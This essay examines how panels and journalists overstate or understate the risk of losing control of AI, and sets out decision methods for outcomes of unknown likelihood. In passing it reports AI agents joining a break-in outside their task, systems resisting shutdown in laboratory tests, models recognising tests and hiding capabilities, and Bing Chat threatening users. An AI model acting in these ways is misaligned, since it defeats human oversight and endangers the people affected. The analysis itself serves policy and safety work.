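| Part | Omission | Overstatement | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Missing | Extinction, as the end of a process already under way | Permanent loss of control |
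| Mechanism | Missing | "Escape", then resistance to everything | An unintended goal and resistance to correction |
| Conditions | Missing | Treated as already met | Four, with evidence on the disputed ones |
| Likelihood status | Missing | Implied to be high | Unknown, in the opening sentence |
| Confidence | Missing | Implied to be complete | Different for different conditions |
| Signposts | None | None | One in each direction |

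Every sentence of the omission is true, but a minister who read it would learn only that a break-in happened, not why anyone thinks it matters beyond the two companies. The overstatement gives no probability, and its most alarming claim is properly hedged with "could", but the present tense of its opening sentence and the "will" near the end make it misleading.

The pattern takes about three times as many words as either of the others, so it is too long for most summaries. In a summary, its opening sentence can stand alone because it contains the outcome and the likelihood status, the two parts a reader most needs.

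### How one finding changed in the retelling

The July report's executive summary separates its warning about catastrophic outcomes from its remark that there are no scientific guarantees AI agents will obey instructions.

Bengio, as co-chair, also said in the United Nations press release that, with evidence of deceptive AI growing, "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This statement changed the missing guarantee from one of obedience to one against catastrophe. It also left out the gap in risk management, which is the part governments could do something about.

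Bengio was more careful at the launch. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he repeated the report's own sentence almost word for word, stressed how uncertain the technology's future was, and said that companies could hit a wall the next month, though there was no evidence of a plateau. None of this appears in the headlines below.

The Reuters story published by Business Standard as *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) opens by attributing the "no guarantees" warning to the panel. The forty experts had agreed to "may lead to", but the stronger wording came from co-chair Bengio. Reuters printed his full statement two paragraphs later, so readers who got that far could see the conditions he had attached.

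Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, presented the lack of a guarantee as the report's "startling conclusion". The headline replaced "cannot guarantee that it will not" with "could", much as the Government Office for Science strengthened its wording on existential harm between 2023 and 2026. The headline also omitted the malicious users, presenting AI as the sole cause of the harm.

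Other editors went further. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) has no verb, and so no hedge such as "could". UN News' *‘The science is here’* put the subheading "Better world or catastrophic harm?" above Bengio's words, as if those were the only two possibilities. The Jerusalem Post's page title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, probably began as a careless compression of the Reuters story, since the panel gave no such warning. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, opened with the finding that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, but did not mention in its opening that this happened in laboratories.

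Some retellings understated the finding. Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) left the severe outcomes out of its headline. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) did the same, though it quoted Bengio in full. It also shortened a statement by the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high, replacing the quoted words with an ellipsis.

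In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know." This message is reasonable as politics but wrong as a description of loss of control, because nobody knows how likely that outcome is.

The largest change in meaning came in the panel's own press release, before any journalist was involved. If the release had included the report's sentence and said plainly that the likelihood was unknown, reporters could have quoted both. These are only a few English-language stories, and several draw on the same Reuters and UN material, so they can't show how the world's press treated the report.

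### The panel's second attempt

The panel has since added loss of control to its thematic briefs, and its wording is close to exemplary for an outcome of unknown likelihood. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026) examines the Hugging Face break-in and states that it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The United Nations press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the panel neither predicts such an outcome nor takes the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

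Unlike the July report, the brief also defines loss of control, as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is broader than the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, and the July break-in might briefly have met it. In the release, Bengio lists a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and says "all three came together" that summer. His list leaves out the recovery link, which did not hold in July.

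Unfortunately the same release contains the sentence "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." That is what travelled:

- Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) leaves out that the panel made no prediction.
- The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) widens the claim from one model of safeguarding to the whole of AI safety.
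- Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) turns a brief that makes no recommendations into a demand.

The sentence in a press release that begins "in simple terms" is likely to become the headline, so it should include the limits of the finding.

The brief has also drawn criticism from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that it treats a failure of corporate oversight as a property of the model. They note that it says some experts find human extinction plausible and others find it highly unlikely, then concludes that there is "[n]o reliable estimate". They argue that this presumed neutrality serves to justify concern, when liability for corporate misconduct would be reason enough to act.

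"No reliable estimate" is accurate, and the wording should not change because someone may use it to support a policy. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the brief's other wording. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but later says that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group's benefit. A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing that agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it lay outside their task. Tucker and colleagues' argument that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do is less convincing, because nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face. But they are right that the finding should include human decisions, so its conditions should cover the developer's choices, such as running the tests without the public product's protections.

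### When the worst case became business as usual

Climate research has a well-documented case of overstatement. In 2011, modelling teams published four greenhouse gas pathways as common inputs for climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, adds about 8.5 watts per square metre of heating by 2100, roughly three times the human-caused heating in 2019. It assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow progress in energy technology, heavy coal use and no climate policy. It was useful, partly because the effects of strong heating are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

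In 2014 the IPCC wrote that without additional efforts to limit emissions the world would follow a path between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Many researchers then compared only the highest pathway with a low one and gradually came to call the highest "business as usual", treating the top of a range as the expected case. The highest pathway also could not properly serve as a baseline for the others, because the pathways came from different teams with different assumptions about population and the economy.

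In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a comment in Nature, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) criticised the use of RCP8.5 as a "business as usual" scenario. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought policies already in place would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They warned that presenting the extreme as likely could cause defeatism and poor planning. They wanted scientists to keep studying it but describe it as an unlikely worst case. To support their argument, they also reported that coal use was thought to have peaked in 2013. It has since set new records, though these are still very far from a fivefold increase.

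Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on estimates of emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Another defence of RCP8.5, which Hausfather and Peters had acknowledged, is that warming soils and thawing permafrost might release enough carbon to produce very high concentrations from lower emissions. That possibility is a good reason to keep studying extreme warming, but it doesn't make the coal use assumed in RCP8.5 more likely.

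In its 2021 report, the IPCC called the likelihood of such high emissions low, and in its 2022 report on cutting emissions it added that they could not be ruled out. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC cycle, went further and judged the old top level of emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Their new "high" scenario is lower, and a separate "medium" one represents current policies, so nobody has to use the worst case as the baseline. They also found many of the old low-emission pathways inconsistent with what has happened since 2020, so the range has narrowed at both ends.

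The phrase "if current trends continue" can make one AI scenario the default without anyone arguing for it. Assessors should say which scenario they expect, if any, and when they made that judgement. They should not infer that the fastest scenario will prove too extreme, because most forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress.

### Evidence that scientists understate

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate rather than exaggerate. They reviewed studies that compared predictions with later observations and found that scientists had underpredicted at least some important features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science, and had overpredicted less often. Their cases included ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration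 of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. They suggested that norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation make dramatic results feel unscientific, so researchers demand more evidence before publishing them.

The evidence is mixed. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Scientists apparently did well on average temperature, which they understood, and tended to understate less familiar processes such as the behaviour of ice. Loss of control is more like the less familiar processes. Michael Oppenheimer worked on both the least-drama paper and the earlier criticism of IPCC consensus, so the two are not independent.

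Ressa described a similar pressure at the UN launch. Forty people from 37 countries wrote the report in about a month and a half, and Ressa said that such a group builds "toward the center" rather than drifting towards the most alarming claim. Ressa concluded that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum that everyone agreed on. The report's disclaimer implies less agreement than that, since members are not expected to endorse every point. Claims can also survive negotiation because they are vague, so consensus does not guarantee that the true risk is at least as high as the text suggests. Still, Ressa's account plausibly explains how a panel could end up with 80 words on loss of control.

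Ressa also observed that careful, hedged warnings get less attention than loud ones. If so, understating a finding and exaggerating it do not cancel out. Officials who read the full report may see a finding that a committee has toned down, while everyone else sees a headline that an editor has exaggerated.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who did not draft the finding can look for either error in about an hour:

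- Read only the summary. The outcome should be there, with its likelihood status in the same sentence.
- Pick the most quotable sentence and read it alone. If the authors would object to it as a headline, they should rewrite it.
- Cross out every "may", "could" and "cannot be ruled out". The text should still make clear whether the likelihood is low, disputed or unknown.
- Find each use of "low confidence" and check that a reader could not take it to mean "improbable".
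- Trace every claim about what AI systems do to its source, and check that the text distinguishes ordinary use, tests and inference.
- Search for "default", "baseline" and "if trends continue", and ask whether the authors expect that case or are describing the top of a range.
- Ask one sceptic and one worried expert to find the sentence that records their view. If either cannot, the finding is incomplete.
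- Look at the list of things the panel does not know. A severe outcome of unknown likelihood should be on it.
- Compare the wording with the previous edition. Where it has become stronger or weaker, the authors should be able to name the evidence that changed.

The reviewer should do the same with the press release and the chair's prepared quotations.

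## What decision-makers can do with an outcome that has no probability

Ministers can often act without knowing how likely an outcome is, because they usually need to judge only whether its likelihood is above or below a certain level. Assessors can calculate that level for any measure a government is considering without saying whether the government should adopt it. This suits panels such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations.

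### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C, the outcome would cause a loss L, and the measure removes a share e of the risk. If the probability of the outcome is p, the expected loss is pL, and the measure reduces it by peL. The measure pays for itself if peL is greater than C, so the break-even probability is:

p* = C/(eL)

With C = 1, L = 10,000 and e = 0.1, p* is 0.1%. The minister then has to judge only whether the probability exceeds 0.1%, and experts who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

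The probability must cover the same period as the cost. In the forecasters' exchange described earlier, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the measure costs 1 once and works until 2100, both groups should support it, although the sceptics' figure is only just above the break-even probability of 0.1%. If it costs 1 every year, they should compare 0.1% with a yearly probability. Spread evenly over 76 years, the sceptics' figure is about 0.0016% a year and the concerned group's is about 0.3%, so only the concerned group should support paying for it.

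The share of the risk that the measure removes, e, matters as much as the loss, and people tend to forget it. If e is only 1%, the break-even probability p* rises from 0.1% to 1%. Nobody has measured how much any safeguard reduces the risk of losing control of AI, so assessors should show p* for several values of e.

US regulators have long used a version of this method for benefits they cannot price. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) draws on his experience running the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs and gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It justified the gap by citing benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of reversing over their own child.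 The gap was at least $200 million, or about 22 lives at the $9 million that the government then assigned to a statistical life. People can sensibly debate whether the unpriced benefits are worth 22 lives. The department did not make this calculation, and Sunstein complains that agencies rarely make their reasoning explicit.

Sunstein also concedes that a break-even calculation may be little more than a hunch without any bound on the benefits. Agencies can look for an upper or lower bound, or compare the benefit with one they have already priced. If they can do neither, they can state the conditions under which the measure would be justified and what information is missing.

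### When the loss is enormous

If the loss L is large enough, the formula will justify almost any measure. If each life is valued at $9 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $72 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk would then break even at a probability of about one in 720,000. If the calculation also counts future generations, the break-even probability falls towards zero. Nobody can show that the probability of a catastrophe from a new technology is that small, so the formula would justify nearly any restriction on AI. It would also justify nearly any crash programme to build AI faster, if someone argued that AI might prevent extinction from another cause.

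In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) therefore limits the method to cases where the uncertainty has bounds. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should go ahead, even if they can't say where in that range the benefits are. The method fails if a technology's harms could be anything from zero to human extinction and its benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars.

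When an outcome has no probability, some philosophers would choose the option that avoids the worst case, but only under certain conditions. Stephen Gardiner, adapting an idea from John Rawls, requires that there are no reliable probabilities, that the worst outcome is unacceptable, and that people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. He adds that the threat must be credible. Sunstein doubts that people often have so little to lose, since eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. A more practical test is to consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would give up by taking the precaution. Regulators can often estimate both roughly without probabilities.

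Past uses of worst-case reasoning are a reason for caution. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster used it to argue against nuclear power, and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". Gardiner later used genetically modified crops as an example. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date, and adds that strict rules on modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food.

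For loss of control, it would help to calculate p* for the main storyline, in which people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all, and to show extinction separately. Otherwise the largest conceivable loss will determine every decision. The calculation should also include any risks the measure creates. Passing the test shows only that a measure is better than doing nothing, and a government might have a thousand measures that pass and money for only twenty.

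### Planning without a best guess

The break-even formula treats a decision as a single choice made now. Governments can usually act in stages, and planning under deep uncertainty uses that flexibility.

Planners under deep uncertainty start with the options and look for the conditions in which each one would fail. They test the options against several storylines and prefer those that do tolerably well in most of them, even if a different option would be best in each. They take cheap or reversible steps first and decide in advance which observations will trigger larger ones. People who disagree about the future can often agree on the first step. The conventional approach is instead to agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) cites the criticism that this "predict-then-act" approach encourages experts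 to appear more confident than they are.

The IPCC has moved towards this approach gradually. In 2001 it described climate policy as a series of decisions, in which the useful question is what to do in the near term. For the sixth assessment, the physical science working group gave its low-confidence sea-level projections to the adaptation working group, which used them to test coastal defences. The IPCC concluded with high confidence that such methods were helping people make timely decisions. Most of the people who wrote the 2024 article also wrote for that assessment, so they were partly judging their own work.

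This kind of planning can be useful even when there is a probability. Suppose scientists put the chance of an extreme storm between 0 and 5%, and flood managers would build one kind of defence at 1% and another at 5%. The break-even probability in the formula then lies inside the range, so the range does not settle the decision.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates opened in 1984, protects London from storm surges in the North Sea. Its designers expected the system to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a six-year project to plan the Thames estuary's defences up to 2100. Upgrading or replacing the barrier would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion. Nobody could say how high the water would rise, because climate models left out the rapid loss of ice.

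The planners' central scenario was a rise of 0.9 metres in extreme water levels by 2100. They also commissioned a worst plausible case, called H++, which had no probability attached. The first version added up the largest plausible contribution from every source, giving 4.2 metres. After new modelling and a closer look at past climates, scientists reduced it to 2.7 metres.

The planners used H++ to find out which options would fail, and at what water level, rather than designing the defences for it. Raising the existing walls would be enough for a small rise, and improving the present barrier would cope with about 2.3 metres. Only a new barrage would cope with 4.2 metres. The routes through the century were the same until the water had risen by more than 50 centimetres, and even then the planners could switch between them cheaply. H++ changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the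 immediate decisions, so the Environment Agency could start work without resolving the scientific dispute.

For each option, the planners estimated the water level at which London would need it and allowed for the time it would take to build. According to Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), work to raise the defences downstream of the barrier is triggered when the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring at Southend in any year exceeds 5.24 metres above the standard reference point.

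The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes to flooding. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The revised plan of 2023, summarised in the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, requires higher defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. It also moves the choice of a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency had originally favoured two of the options, but it kept them all open because their costs and benefits had moved closer together.

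Planners have therefore shown that they can revise the plan, but they have not yet faced its hardest decision. The worst case, H++, also needs revising. Weeks, Allison and colleagues propose a replacement in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK*, because the current version dates from 2009 and does not reflect what scientists have since learned about unstable ice sheets.

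### Using the method for AI

A government could test its options for AI in the same way. The table uses the two loss-of-control storylines and a third in which people keep control with familiar methods, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The entries are illustrative judgements.

| Measure | A system resists control | People gradually hand over decisions | AI stays controllable | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
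| Compulsory incident reports | Reveals early attempts, if developers notice them | Little help, since there may be no incident to report | Some paperwork, and better data on ordinary faults | Easy |
| Drills in running essential services without AI | Speeds up recovery | Keeps staff in practice | Useful in any power cut or software failure | Easy |
| Limits on what AI may do in essential services | Reduces access, if software enforces the limits | Slows the handover | Gives up some savings | Fairly easy |
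| A halt to training more capable systems | Buys time | Does not stop the handover to existing systems | Gives up large benefits | Easy to lift, but the lost benefits may be permanent |

The drills do reasonably well in all three storylines, so they are a natural first step. A halt does well in one storyline and badly in another, so a government might instead prepare for one and decide what would trigger it. The table does not determine the choice, because a minister convinced that the first storyline is coming true could reasonably want a halt at once, while another might think even the drills a waste of money.

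The Thames method relies on two advantages that AI planners lack. The first is a reliable gauge. Planners can measure the sea every day without changing how it behaves, whereas AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The second is time, because the water rises by millimetres a year. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, it will grow to between 11 and 64 times its starting level in the two years a law might take to pass and enforce. Triggers for AI therefore have to come much earlier than the danger they are meant to prevent, and governments should do the slow work, such as drafting the law and training inspectors, before any trigger is reached.

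### The safeguards of 2025

AI developers have already acted on a severe outcome without having a probability for it. In 2025, some companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice develop a biological weapon, and they did so without waiting for evidence that a model had given such help.

The response was fairly mild, because developers still released the models to the public. Developers have to pay to build and run such safeguards, and biologists lose time whenever a safeguard blocks a legitimate question. Both burdens are limited, and developers can loosen the safeguards if a model passes better tests.

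A hypothetical example shows why this could be worth the cost. Suppose the safeguards cost a total of $100 million a year, an engineered outbreak would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of the outbreaks that the model would otherwise make possible. The safeguards would break even if the probability of such an outbreak without them were 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000. If they cost $5 billion a year, the break-even probability would be 1%.

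The weak point is again e, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, so one careful company may remove very little of the risk. Developers also ran the tests and chose the response themselves. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage such risks. Bengio and colleagues note that most of these measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write some of them into law. A rule that depends on a test will also fail if the model recognises the test and hides its capabilities.

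The rule also works only where a test could have ruled the risk out, as the biology tests could. No existing test could show that a future system could not escape human control, so "could not rule out" would trigger the safeguards for every system. A developer could use a narrower version, for instance by keeping agents in hacking tests off any network connected to the internet unless a skilled team had tried and failed to find a way out.

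### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Governments disagree about how much evidence they should require before regulating AI, and so do researchers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks because the evidence they receive is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a safety record can look good until an unprecedented disaster happens.

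They add that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that a call for more evidence can be a stalling tactic, but not that AI is as dangerous as tobacco. Someone with a commercial motive can still be right that the evidence is thin.

Opponents of early strict rules want evidence first. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. Bengio and colleagues, who take no side, warn that governments that act too early can entrench ineffective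 interventions. The examples of nuclear power and modified crops suggest that this danger is real. Repealing a law may take years, much longer than a developer needs to loosen a safeguard.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing evidence.

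They list 15 such objectives. Governments could require developers to register advanced systems, commission independent risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had met nine and partly met five. Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute. They argue for legal duties because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court, so some of the evidence would otherwise never exist.

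Casper and colleagues call the risk of burdening some companies with unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which seems hasty. Small developers would find it harder to produce the required documents than OpenAI would, and a regulator without expert staff could collect thousands of reports and learn little from them. But the break-even probability for a light rule can be very low. With L still at 10,000, a reporting rule that costs 0.01 and removes only 1% of the risk breaks even at 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold for the first measure in this section, not counting the value of the information.

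In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers had argued for a high standard of evidence, but only for "highly committal policy". They too wanted better evidence, and they proposed classifying the risks, studying the marginal risk of AI for each, classifying possible policies, and drawing up a blueprint that matches candidate policies to different conditions in society. They also called for a registry, evaluations, monitoring, incident reports and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. All 17 returned to the subject with three more co-authors in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025).

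Casper and colleagues called the four main proposals of 2024 "unworkably vague" and criticised five of the 17 people who wrote them for not disclosing ties to industry. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the blueprint deserves a more charitable reading, because a list of policies that a government would consider under stated conditions is close to what the Thames planners drew up. Such a list could include the triggers that AI policy mostly lacks.

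Both groups want registries, evaluations and incident reports. They differ mainly over whether regulators should require developers to supply them. The Hugging Face break-in supports a requirement, because OpenAI could decide which period the outside investigators examined and redact what they wrote.

Even a light rule can stay in force after it is no longer needed. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving each rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it. Assessors can help by asking governments which measures they would consider if a signpost were reached, and publishing the answers beside that signpost. A later minister could still decline to act, but would have to explain what had changed.
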